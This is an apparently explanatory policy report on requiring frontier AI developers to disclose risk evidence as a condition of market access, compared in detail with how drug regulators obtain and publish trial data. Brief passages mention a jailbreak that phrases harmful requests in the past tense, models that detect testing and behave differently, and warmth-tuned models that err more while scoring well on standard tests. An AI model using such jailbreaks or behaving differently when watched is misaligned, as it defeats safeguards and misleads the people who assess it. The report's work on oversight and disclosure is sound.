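# Making market access for AI models depend on disclosing evidence

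## What does it mean to make market access depend on evidence?

A market-access condition is a requirement that a company must meet to release or sell a product in a country. Governments set such conditions for medicines, aircraft and many household goods. For artificial intelligence (AI) models, the condition could be that the developer discloses the evidence about a model's risks to someone able to judge that evidence.

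The rule would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can converse, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Laws define these models by the computing power used in training, by capability or by the size of the developer. Few organisations build them. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, and 91% of notable models came from the private sector. For most governments, the developer is therefore a foreign seller governed by the law of its home state, and permission to sell is one of the few things they can withhold from it.

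### What developers know and outsiders do not

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis with more than 100 expert contributors, points out that developers of frontier models know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how the models did on internal tests, but that much of this evidence never leaves the company. Outsiders can hardly check it by rebuilding a model, because training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the report, that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

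Governments are often no better placed. Some laws now require some disclosure, but the United Nations panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. It concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", whereas the pharmaceutical and aeronautical industries face rigorous independent assessment.

The missing evidence falls into five kinds, and a developer has a different reason to guard each.

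| Kind of evidence | Example | What the developer fears |
|---|---|---|
| Development records | The sources of the training data and the filters applied to them | Rivals copy the method; copyright owners sue |
| Test results | A trial of whether the model helps novices make a biological weapon | The details instruct attackers; the result delays the release |
| Safeguard data | The share of harmful requests that get past the model's refusals, and the wording that worked | Attackers reuse the wording |
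| Incident and usage records | Conversations that preceded a user's death | Lawsuits, bad publicity, a breach of users' privacy |
| Access to the models themselves, unreleased ones included | A session in which an outside tester probes a model that only staff use | Theft of the model; rivals learn what is coming |

Development records, test results and safeguard data each bear on risk differently. Development records matter because, as Bengio and colleagues report, filtering the training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats at all. Test results matter because several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and outsiders need the results to judge how close those decisions were. Safeguard data can include specific ways to get past a model's safety training, which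 are as useful to criminals as to inspectors. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

A legal duty of secrecy on whoever reads the evidence largely addresses a developer's fear of rivals, attackers or thieves, provided that the reader can keep a secret. It does much less for a developer that fears what the reader will conclude. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information about training data, including intellectual property and security, but add that silence can also hide questionable practices, such as the use of unlicensed material. Outsiders cannot tell from a company's silence which motive it has.

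### Who could examine the evidence

An assessor is whoever examines the evidence. It may be a regulator, a government testing institute such as the UK's AI Security Institute, an outside expert appointed by a regulator, or an international scientific panel. According to the United Nations panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. A government could therefore win the right to see a developer's files and still be unable to evaluate them.

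Two international panels on AI pool experts from many countries, but neither can compel a company to disclose anything.

The older one produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments launched at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The founding statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), defines the task as summarising the best existing research "rather than producing new material". The working rules for the first edition, which appeared as the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), call for syntheses of the scientific literature and openness about sources. They exempt government secrets from this openness but not company secrets, and they contain no procedure for demanding a document from a developer or keeping one confidential. Anthropic, Google DeepMind,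 Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the 2026 edition, but these documents do not oblige reviewers to reveal what they know.

The United Nations created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's 40 members synthesise and analyse "existing research" and may "consult informally with external experts". The only strict disclosure duty in the resolution applies to candidates for the Panel, who must declare their conflicts of interest. The resolution names the private sector once, in a paragraph that encourages voluntary support. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel says that the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

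In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and left the Panel's rules of procedure undefined. The Panel could perhaps adopt a procedure for receiving confidential material that companies or governments volunteer. However, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms, which might make competitors reluctant to share their secrets. The Panel could not give itself the power to compel disclosure. In practice, that power has to come from a state or the European Union.

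### Approval, filing and on-demand power

A government can make market access depend on evidence in three ways. Under approval, a developer cannot legally sell a model until a regulator has examined the evidence and agreed to the sale. Under filing, the developer must submit evidence by a set time but need not wait for a decision. Under an on-demand power, a regulator can require evidence or access to the model whenever it chooses, and developers who don't comply face fines or removal from the market.

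Heron is an imaginary model whose developer plans to release it abroad on 1 June. In April the developer ran a trial in which novices using Heron with its safeguards switched off planned one step of a dangerous biological experiment better than novices who had only a search engine. Heron refused most, but not all, of the requests when the safeguards were on.

In a country that requires approval, the developer includes the April trial in a dossier, the organised evidence that a company submits about one product. The regulator reads the dossier before Heron goes on sale. If officials doubt the safeguards, they can ask for another trial, and Heron stays off the market while the developer runs it. A developer that refuses to submit anything doesn't get approval, so it can't lawfully sell its model there. The regulator has no need to fine the developer or go to court unless it sells without approval.

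Suppose the country instead requires developers to file their evidence at least 30 days before release. The regulator receives the April trial results by 2 May. Heron goes on sale on 1 June, whether or not an official has opened the file. If the results alarm the regulator, it needs another legal power to stop the release. If the developer files nothing, it may not lawfully release Heron, but if it does so anyway, the regulator has to notice and bring a case while people are already using the model. An incomplete filing is probably a more likely problem. The developer can meet the deadline with a summary that mentions "biological testing" but leaves out the result.

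If the regulator can only request evidence on demand, Heron goes on sale on 1 June and the regulator has received nothing. In September, a news report about a misuse attempt prompts officials to ask for all biological testing, and they receive the April trial in October. If the developer refuses to hand over evidence, it faces fines and perhaps an order taking Heron off the market, which it may contest in court while it continues selling. The design's weakness is that officials must know enough to ask, but they can also ask about things that nobody foresaw when drafting the filing form.

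The designs differ most in whom delay hurts. Under approval, the developer loses sales each week it withholds evidence, while under an on-demand power, the regulator goes without evidence about a product already in use. No design deals well with a developer that conceals the April trial altogether, since a regulator is unlikely to notice that a document is missing if it never knew the document existed.

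Requiring approval also changes what companies do before they apply. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, treat compulsory testing combined with a veto as the core of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) system for medicines. The regulator probably sets a higher bar for release than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more and keeps closer to the methods the regulator prefers. Most of the cost comes from those experiments rather than the final decision. A firm with a stream of future products also has reason to stay on good terms with the official who will judge the next one. A duty to report test results, with no decision attached, does not create these incentives. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which made developers of certain powerful models report some test results to the US government. President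 Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Governments can combine the designs. *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined what AI oversight could borrow from the FDA. It proposed an approval gate before release, compulsory notice of large training runs and documentation of models and datasets, and strong powers to investigate, on the grounds that the developer should carry the burden of proof. If a regulator can only request evidence on demand, much of that burden stays with the regulator, because it must first find a reason to ask.

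### Who sees the evidence, and whether it exists yet

A developer can satisfy any of these designs without telling the public anything. Confidential disclosure to a regulator, the usual starting point for drug trials, lets officials study the phrases that defeated Heron's safeguards without spreading them. But everyone else then has to trust the officials' interpretation. This is a real drawback because, as the Ada Lovelace Institute warned, regulators may rely on the AI industry for expertise and gradually move towards its point of view.

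The regulator might share the material with other assessors, such as a testing institute, a university laboratory or a foreign counterpart. It would need legal authority to do so, and the recipients would have to keep the same information confidential. Sharing would give the regulator a second opinion and sometimes access to methods it lacks. One such method is to examine a model's internal activity for signs that the model is being dishonest. Outsiders can do this with a closed model only if, as the United Nations panel puts it, "trusted evaluation organizations get deeper access".

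Publication is the widest form of disclosure, and nobody can reverse it. It suits test methods and summary results far better than working attacks or users' conversations. International panels can use published evidence most readily, because their job is to synthesise research and a confidential dossier is hard to cite. Openness about sources is also part of the job for the *International AI Safety Report*.

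A duty to hand over evidence differs from a duty to produce it. If Heron's developer had never run the April trial, a rule that covered only existing documents would have yielded nothing, and a cautious company lawyer might advise against running such trials. Approval largely avoids this problem, since the regulator can withhold approval until the developer has run the trial. A filing rule avoids it only if the rule names the tests that the file must contain. With an on-demand power, the wording of the law determines whether the regulator can demand new tests, which is presumably why the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for a power to "require evidence generation" as well as to investigate.

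The distinction might matter more for AI than elsewhere because existing tests can mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. An assessor given all those scores would have missed the problem. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Full disclosure gives an assessor only what the developer knows, and the developer may be unaware of such problems.

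### What the condition depends on

How much evidence a country can obtain depends on what its market is worth to the developer. A developer that refuses to disclose evidence loses sales there, but one that complies has to pay for the work, accept delay and risk leaks. A country with a large, rich market can therefore require a lot of evidence before developers prefer to stay away, while a country with a small market may get no evidence and only deprive its own citizens of the product.

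The threat also weakens if the model can reach users anyway. Some developers release open weights, publishing a model's parameters for others to download, run and change, and no regulator can recall the copies. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a rule about sale does not obviously cover a model that only the company's own staff use.

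It also matters who sees the evidence after the first recipient. A regulator that receives the results of the April trial under a strict duty of secrecy may protect its own public very well, while leaving every other government and both international panels knowing no more about Heron than they did in March.

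## How do drug regulators obtain confidential trial data, and who else sees it?

For decades, drug companies have given regulators confidential trial plans, safety reports and, in the United States, individual patients' results, because they cannot lawfully sell a new drug otherwise. Until about 2010, regulators kept most of this evidence confidential. Doctors and independent scientists had to rely on what companies chose to publish. Researchers who compared medical journals with the regulators' files found that the journals made drugs look better than they were.

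### How the United States came to require approval

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company, an American drug maker, dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had not tested it for toxicity, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA could block a sale, but companies didn't need its approval. If the agency raised no objection within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180, they could start selling.

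The weakness of that design showed in 1960, when the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, found the safety evidence thin. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time, and it was still pending in late 1961 when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States largely escaped this harm, but Merrell had already given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, nominally for testing, because the law barely regulated trials.

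Congress closed both gaps with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments of 1962. Since then, a company has needed the FDA's positive approval to sell a new drug. To get it, the company must show that the drug is safe and, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations", that it works. It must also notify the FDA before testing a drug on people.

The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938. By 1984 it had considered 3,443 products and judged 1,051 ineffective. Companies had sold these products for years without good evidence that they worked, because nobody had required that evidence as a condition of sale. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) treats this as the main lesson of the FDA's history. The drug industry was largely opaque before the agency existed, and companies invested in research and documentation because they could not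 reach the market without them.

### Permission for trials and agreed protocols

Ostrel is an imaginary migraine pill that its maker wants to sell in the United States and the European Union. Before giving it to any American patient, the company sends the FDA its animal studies, details of how it makes the pill and a plan for the first trial. The trial can start after 30 days if the FDA does not object and an ethics committee agrees.

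In the EU, national authorities authorise trials, while the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates the finished drug for the whole bloc. Ostrel's trial cannot begin in a country until that country has authorised it. The company applies for trial authorisation through a shared portal, which received about 200 new applications a month between January 2023 and January 2025, according to EMA's *Key achievements in 2025*.

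Through these early steps, regulators learn that a trial exists before anyone knows its result. If the company later leaves an unfavourable trial out of its application, officials have a record to check the application against. The record is incomplete, since a company can run a trial in a country that doesn't report it to either agency, but it makes secretly omitting a trial much riskier.

Before the large final trials, the maker of Ostrel can also ask the FDA to agree to each trial's protocol, which sets out in advance whom the trial will enrol, what it will measure and how statisticians will analyse the results. The FDA aims to answer within 45 days. It can later withdraw from a written agreement only in narrow circumstances, such as the discovery of a serious scientific problem after the trial has begun. The EMA gives scientific advice on protocols, but this advice binds neither side.

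Suppose the Ostrel protocol names the number of migraine days per month as the main outcome. If patients on Ostrel have as many migraine days as patients on placebo but sleep better, the company will struggle to present the trial to a regulator as a success. It could more easily persuade journal readers who have never seen the protocol.

### What each agency receives

After the trials, the company assembles a dossier in a format that both the FDA and the EMA use. It contains summaries, manufacturing information, animal studies and a clinical study report for each trial. A clinical study report can be thousands of pages long and includes the protocol, the statistical methods, tables of results and descriptions of serious side effects.

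The FDA also receives patient-level data, the measurements and side effects recorded for each patient in a trial. For trials that began after 17 December 2016, companies must generally submit these data in a standard electronic form that the agency's statisticians can analyse themselves. If a study report shows that 4% of patients on Ostrel had abnormal liver tests, an FDA statistician can use the patient-level data to see when each abnormality appeared, whether those patients were taking other drugs and how many of them left the trial. The statistician can also recalculate the main result under different assumptions about patients who dropped out.

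The EMA has mostly relied on the company's own analysis. EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* says companies submit either aggregated summaries or PDF listings of individual patients, and acknowledges that this can hinder analysis and slow the evaluation. The agency has the legal power to ask a company for raw data at any time, as the trade publication Pink Sheet's *EMA To See If Reviewing Patient-Level Data Can Speed Up Drug Evaluations* noted. But it has not routinely required raw data, and it has lacked the software and staff to use them.

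In 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began a voluntary pilot in which companies submit clinical study data. Psarelli (2025), in *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, listed ten applications in the pilot by June 2025, very few for an agency that recommended 114 medicines in 2024 alone. The agency hoped that doing its own analysis of the data would help it understand trial results, send companies fewer questions and choose better which trial sites to inspect. Psarelli reports that early experience matched these hopes, but it is hard to know from ten voluntary applications how far the benefits would extend to a company with something to hide.

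The EMA is now moving towards the American practice. Under the HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group's *NDSG workplan 2026-2028* (2026), drugs in the EU-wide procedure will shift from the pilot to systematic submission of patient-level data between 2026 and 2028. The change accompanies a new EU medicines law, which enters into force on 23 December 2026 and will mostly apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. Until the transition is complete, the two agencies can judge the same drug on quite different evidence.

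### Inspection, decision and monitoring after sale

Both agencies check parts of the dossier through inspections. Inspectors visit hospitals to compare patients' original records with what the company submitted, and they visit the factories that will make the drug. The FDA sends its own staff, while the EMA asks national inspectors to go.

Such checks can uncover things that statistical analysis of a dossier could not prove. In a safety trial of the antibiotic telithromycin with more than 24,000 patients, FDA investigators found that the doctor who had enrolled the most patients had fabricated data, for which she went to prison. But the FDA deserves only partial credit, because it approved the drug in 2004, relying partly on reports from patients abroad, and later restricted its use after cases of severe liver damage.

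While officials read the dossier, they send the company questions. For a new type of drug, the FDA normally aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application, or six for a priority drug. The EMA allows 210 days for assessment, not counting the time the company takes to prepare its answers. If the maker of Ostrel takes four months to explain the liver tests, its European sales start four months later.

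The FDA ends its review by either approving the application or issuing a complete response letter, which explains why the agency won't approve the application in its present form. At the EMA, a committee of national experts gives an opinion, and the European Commission then makes the binding decision, usually within 67 days, according to Pink Sheet's *European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates*.

After sales begin, the company must still report serious unexpected side effects within 15 days, send periodic safety reviews and carry out any further studies the regulator has ordered. But the regulator has less leverage by then, and the AI Now Institute sees a significant drop in the FDA's ability to act. In 2011, for example, the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker complete another trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA proposed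 withdrawing the drug in 2020, but it remained on the market until April 2023.

### What companies get in return

Companies give up this much information partly because the law limits what others can do with it. The first protection is secrecy. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. The FDA goes further in its own regulations and promises not to reveal even that an unapproved application exists, as Arnold & Porter's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law And Tradition* (2025) points out. Arnold & Porter is a law firm that advises drug companies.

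The second protection, data exclusivity, restricts use of the evidence rather than access to it. A company that wants to sell a generic copy of Ostrel doesn't have to repeat the migraine trials. It shows that its pill delivers the same ingredient to the bloodstream in the same way, and the regulator relies on the original company's trials for the rest. Data exclusivity blocks this shortcut for a fixed number of years. A rival could in principle apply sooner by running its own full set of trials, but that would cost far more. Patents are separate and may keep rivals off the market for longer.

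| Market and product | When a rival can apply using the original trials | When the rival can sell |
|---|---|---|
| United States, new chemical drug | After 5 years, or 4 if it challenges a patent | After the FDA approves its application |
| United States, biological medicine | After 4 years | After 12 years |
| EU, rules before the 2026 law applies | After 8 years | After 10 years, or 11 if the company adds an important new use |
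| EU, 2026 law | After 8 years | After 9 years, with extensions up to 11, or 12 with a voucher |

*New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes the new EU terms. A company that develops a priority antibiotic earns a voucher, which it can use to protect another of its products for an extra year. Rare-disease drugs instead get nine years of exclusivity, with up to two more for breakthroughs.

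The shorter standard period in the EU lets regulators offer companies additional years in exchange for more useful evidence. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, companies must now earn those years, and testing the drug against a relevant existing treatment, as the EMA advises, can help them qualify. Companies often prefer to test against a placebo because it is easier to beat, but a doctor deciding whether to switch a patient to Ostrel would rather know whether it works better than the pill the patient already takes.

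Even if trial results become public, a European regulator may not rely on them for a rival's application until the exclusivity period ends. This protection doesn't automatically extend to other countries, though the World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement requires its members to protect undisclosed trial data against unfair commercial use. The lack of automatic protection abroad accounts for much of the industry's resistance to publication.

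### What the regulators' files contained that the journals did not

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs at the FDA, used the agency's files to check the medical literature. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues gathered the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. They found some on the FDA's website and obtained others through freedom-of-information requests. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For each trial, the team recorded whether the FDA had judged the result positive on the main outcome, then looked for a matching journal article.

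The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published in a journal, 11 were published in articles that conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published in articles that agreed with the FDA's judgment. A psychiatrist who read every published article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive. The articles also exaggerated the drugs' benefit over placebo, by 32% overall and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

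All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the team combined the FDA's results, which suggests the agency had not approved useless pills. But doctors had been prescribing them with an inflated idea of how well they worked. The study could not establish who was responsible, since a trial may go unpublished because the company withholds it, its investigators lose interest or a journal rejects it. Turner and colleagues repeated the study in 2022 for four newer antidepressants and found that reporting had improved somewhat. Half of the 30 trials were negative or questionable, and journals had openly reported about half of those.

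The FDA's reviews are only summaries by officials, so researchers sometimes need the company's full reports. The best-known fight over such reports concerned Tamiflu, an influenza drug made by the Swiss company Roche. Governments stockpiled it against a pandemic, and the UK alone spent £424 million. They did so partly because they believed Tamiflu prevented complications such as pneumonia and kept people out of hospital. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had endorsed part of that belief in 2006, relying on a Roche-funded article that pooled ten trials.

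In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that eight of the ten trials had never appeared in full in a journal. The Cochrane team, led by Tom Jefferson, asked Roche for the data. Roche offered access if the reviewers signed a confidentiality agreement and kept the agreement itself secret. They declined. Roche then sent partial reports, and the team got more from the EMA. After a public campaign by the *British Medical Journal*, Roche released full reports of 77 trials in 2013, about four years after the first request.

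The completed review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014), drew on 107 clinical study reports. It covered 20 trials of Tamiflu and 26 of a similar drug, with more than 24,000 participants. Jefferson and colleagues found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and caused more nausea and vomiting. They found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. Many trials had used no strict definition of pneumonia, so the meaning of the reported reductions in pneumonia was unclear.

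The full reports did not settle the matter. Dobson and colleagues (2015), with funding from Roche, analysed patient-level data from nine trials. Looking only at patients with confirmed influenza, they found that 0.6% of those on Tamiflu entered hospital, compared with 1.7% on placebo. Cochrane had counted everyone treated in the trials, including people who turned out not to have influenza, which is closer to what happens in a doctor's surgery. But outsiders could now see why the analyses disagreed. The FDA had seen the problem much earlier and required the drug's label to state that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications, but this did little to restrain the governments that were buying it.

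Assessors who influence whether insurers pay for a drug, rather than whether it can be sold, can sometimes obtain evidence too. Germany's IQWiG, an institute that advises on which drugs public insurance should cover, asked Pfizer for data from all its trials of the antidepressant reboxetine, which European regulators had approved in 1997. Pfizer refused at first, and the institute concluded in a draft report that such incomplete evidence could not demonstrate a benefit. Pfizer then supplied most of the missing data. Eyding and colleagues (2010) found that 74% of the patient data had been unpublished and that, with everything included, reboxetine did no better than placebo.

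### How outsiders gained access in Europe and Canada

The EMA changed its disclosure policy after a dispute over two slimming pills, orlistat and rimonabant. In 2007 Danish researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre asked the agency for the pills' trial protocols and study reports. It refused, citing the companies' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, and the Ombudsman sided with them in 2010. The EMA released the documents and adopted Policy 0043, under which it discloses documents on request, after removing personal data and anything it accepts as commercially confidential.

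Drug companies went to court to limit such releases. PTC Therapeutics tried to stop the EMA from giving another drug company a study report on Translarna, its treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. PTC argued that all study reports should be confidential. The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* in January 2020, against the advice of its Advocate General. The EMA does not have to presume that a whole report is confidential. A company that objects must identify the passages at issue and explain how their release would specifically and foreseeably harm it. A general fear that competitors might misuse the report is not enough.

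Outsiders who request reports must still know what to ask for and wait to receive it. Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, the EMA publishes reports without waiting for a request. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, its website carries the company's overview and summary of the clinical evidence, the study reports, and appendices containing the protocol, a sample of the form used to record patients' results, and the statistical methods. The agency aims to publish within 60 days of the Commission's decision. The policy also covers withdrawn applications, so a company can't hide a bad trial by withdrawing its application.

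A company may propose to black out commercially confidential passages, but it must justify each one. The EMA generally does not consider clinical data commercially confidential. Readers must register and accept terms of use that forbid them to use the reports to support their own applications for marketing approval. This ban is meant to stop rivals from using the reports to win approval in countries without data exclusivity.

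Publication depended heavily on staff. According to Pink Sheet's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies*, the agency suspended the policy in 2018 to keep its other business running while it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It made an exception for COVID-19 products, but resumed publication for other medicines with new active substances only for opinions from September 2023 onwards. In April 2025, the policy expanded to include rejected applications and major new uses of existing drugs (Kirkegaard, 2025). The plan that Quigley (2024) presented for the EMA in *Revised Scope and updated Toolkit* did not cover generics or biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological medicines.

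Canada discloses about as much trial data as Europe, partly because of the same Tamiflu researchers. Peter Doshi, a member of the Cochrane team, asked Health Canada, the national regulator, for study reports on three vaccines and two similar influenza drugs, including Tamiflu. Health Canada would release them only if Doshi signed a confidentiality agreement. In 2018 the Federal Court found this condition unreasonable, noting that Parliament had passed a law in 2014 to improve transparency about drug safety.

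Under regulations that followed in 2019, most of the clinical information in a drug application stops being confidential business information once Health Canada has made its final decision on the drug. The exceptions are narrow, and mainly cover test methods that only the manufacturer uses and data that the manufacturer didn't rely on to support its proposed use of the drug. Health Canada publishes the information for new drugs, and publishes information from older files on request. A scientist in Kenya could therefore read the Canadian study reports on Ostrel even if Kenya's regulator had never asked for them.

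### The FDA's rejection letters

The FDA receives the most detailed data of the three regulators but has been slower than the other two to release companies' reports. After approving a drug, it publishes its own reviews, which made Turner's study possible, but not the full study reports. In 2018 it began a pilot in which companies could let it publish parts of those reports, but only one drug's maker took part before the agency ended the pilot in 2020. Outsiders can file freedom-of-information requests, which may take years. When a group of scientists requested the file on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, the FDA proposed to release 500 pages a month, which would have taken decades. In January 2022 a federal judge ordered it to release 55,000 pages a month instead.

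Turner could study only drugs that the FDA had approved. Rejected applications remained largely hidden, and companies chose how to describe the rejections to the public. HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters* (2025) cites a 2015 analysis in which FDA staff compared rejection letters with companies' public announcements. The companies had left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. When the FDA had asked for a new trial, companies left out the request 40% of the time.

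In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters under the slogan "radical transparency". All concerned drugs it later approved, and most were already public (Wicks and Butler 2025, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*). The FDA made a larger change that September, when it released 89 letters on pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them, with trade secrets and personal information removed.

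In April 2026, months after the policy began, an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to change it. According to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters*, the company wanted notice before each release, ten days to object, and a written explanation if the FDA went ahead anyway. The agency stopped releasing letters that month. In July, Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) reported that the agency was working on a formal version of the policy, and Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* described a new batch released on 10 July. The United States has therefore made the FDA's reasons for rejecting drugs public, with some interruptions, but keeps most of the underlying reports confidential.

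### What companies fear and what has happened

Companies' main commercial objection is that a study report helps competitors. It shows which doses failed, how the company designed its trials and which arguments the regulator accepted. A rival could save years by learning from the report, or try to use it to win approval in a country that doesn't enforce data exclusivity. The second possibility is more serious, because learning from others' failures is also one of the benefits of publication, and the FDA has defended releasing its letters on that ground.

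Experience in Europe suggests that companies can rarely identify passages whose disclosure would harm them commercially. In the first year of publication under Policy 0070, the EMA released 54 dossiers, totalling about 1.3 million pages. It rejected most of the commercial redactions that companies proposed and accepted redactions on roughly 0.01% of the pages. PTC did eventually lose its European market for Translarna, but that was because further studies hadn't confirmed that the drug worked. The Commission declined to renew its authorisation in March 2025.

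There is little public evidence that a competitor has used a published European or Canadian report to take a company's market. This offers limited reassurance, because a rival that learned something valuable from a report would have no reason to announce it, and a company that stopped developing a drug for fear of publication might never explain why.

Objections to the FDA's letters are more about timing. A European study report normally appears after the decision, whereas a rejection letter can appear while the company is still trying to fix its application. Arnold & Porter found that nearly all of the 89 letters mentioned manufacturing or compliance problems, which could alarm investors and customers even with the specifics blacked out, and that the FDA had not always redacted consistently. The firm also argues that the releases break the agency's own confidentiality rules. One of its lawyers,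 Eva Temkin, repeated this argument at a conference in June 2026, and Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*, reported a further concern that publication may hinder discussion between companies and the FDA. If so, the FDA could lose some of the candour it depends on.

By contrast, a financial analyst quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) called investors' response "unanimously positive". Small companies were less happy, according to BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA's Real-Time CRL Disclosures*, because they wanted to control what investors heard. Losing that control is a real loss to them, but given the 2015 findings it is difficult to count it as a loss to the public.

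Patients' privacy is a stronger reason for caution, especially with rare diseases, where an age, a hospital and an unusual side effect may identify someone. The EMA requires companies to anonymise reports before publication. Branson and colleagues (2020) tested this protection by having investigators try to match patients in an anonymised study report to real people, using public sources such as obituaries and social media. The investigators found a few possible matches but had little confidence in any of them.

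Patient-level data are harder to anonymise while keeping them useful for analysis, and none of the three regulators routinely publishes them. Companies share some voluntarily. On Vivli, a non-profit platform, researchers submit an analysis plan and, if approved, can work on the data in a secure computer system that stops them from copying out individual records. This protects patients better than publication does, and lets outsiders check far more than a study report would. But companies decide which trials to offer, so a scientist who suspects that Ostrel damages the liver may still need its maker's permission to examine the data.

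## Would the drug regulator's model work for frontier AI?

Since 2023, researchers have proposed that AI developers should have to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model, much as drug companies do. A drug has a fixed formula and a named disease to treat, so its maker and the regulator can agree in advance on what a trial will measure. Frontier models are harder to test this way because they have no single use and no standard trial. The researchers disagree about how early a developer should hand over evidence, and about whether the regulator needs it mainly to decide whether to approve a particular model or to learn how such models behave.

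### What developers would submit, and when

The Ada Lovelace Institute based its proposal on the FDA's rules for the highest-risk class of medical devices, which includes pacemakers. It interviewed 20 experts and concluded that the large AI models of 2023 were at least as complex as these devices and could do as much harm. *Certified Safe* (2024) bases its proposal on aircraft certification instead. The manufacturer of a new type of aeroplane and the US Federal Aviation Administration agree on a list of safety requirements and on how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one. *Certified Safe* would apply this procedure to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

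| Stage | Ada Lovelace Institute | *Certified Safe* |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Notice of any large training run | The model's design, a timetable, forecasts of its capabilities and proof of security; training needs the regulator's permission |
| During training | Documentation of the model and its data, with capability tests and a risk assessment | Monitoring by the regulator, which sets requirements for release while the developer plans an experiment to meet each one |
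| Before release | An outside audit and perhaps a trial in real-world conditions; release needs approval | Results of the agreed experiments, which the regulator verifies; release needs approval |
| After release | Reports of incidents and near misses; further evidence on demand | Continued compliance with the safety and security terms of the permit |

Under the aircraft procedure, the regulator of the imaginary model Heron would have known about the April biological trial before it took place, because the developer would have agreed to run it. The developer could not have quietly dropped the trial if the novices did too well. But officials would have to follow the model for months before there was anything to sell. *Certified Safe* also treats two parts of its scheme as major unsolved problems: writing a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe to release, and designing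 experiments that reliably test them.

The AI Now Institute doubts that a regulator could carry out FDA-style review of general-purpose models at all. It thinks this kind of review suits applications, such as a tool that reads medical scans, because officials can test whether a tool with one job does it safely and well. At minimum, it wants compulsory documentation of the underlying models and their training data, so that whoever assesses an application knows what it runs on.

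The institute values approval gates for both drugs and AI mainly because companies must produce information to get through them. Companies are most willing to comply just before they enter a market, whereas a rich technology company can treat a later fine as an ordinary expense. The records would be useful even if the regulator never refused anyone, since investigators could consult them after something went wrong. The institute would also ask for evidence of benefits, because a regulator can hardly weigh risks against benefits that nobody has measured.

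### Where a model differs from a drug

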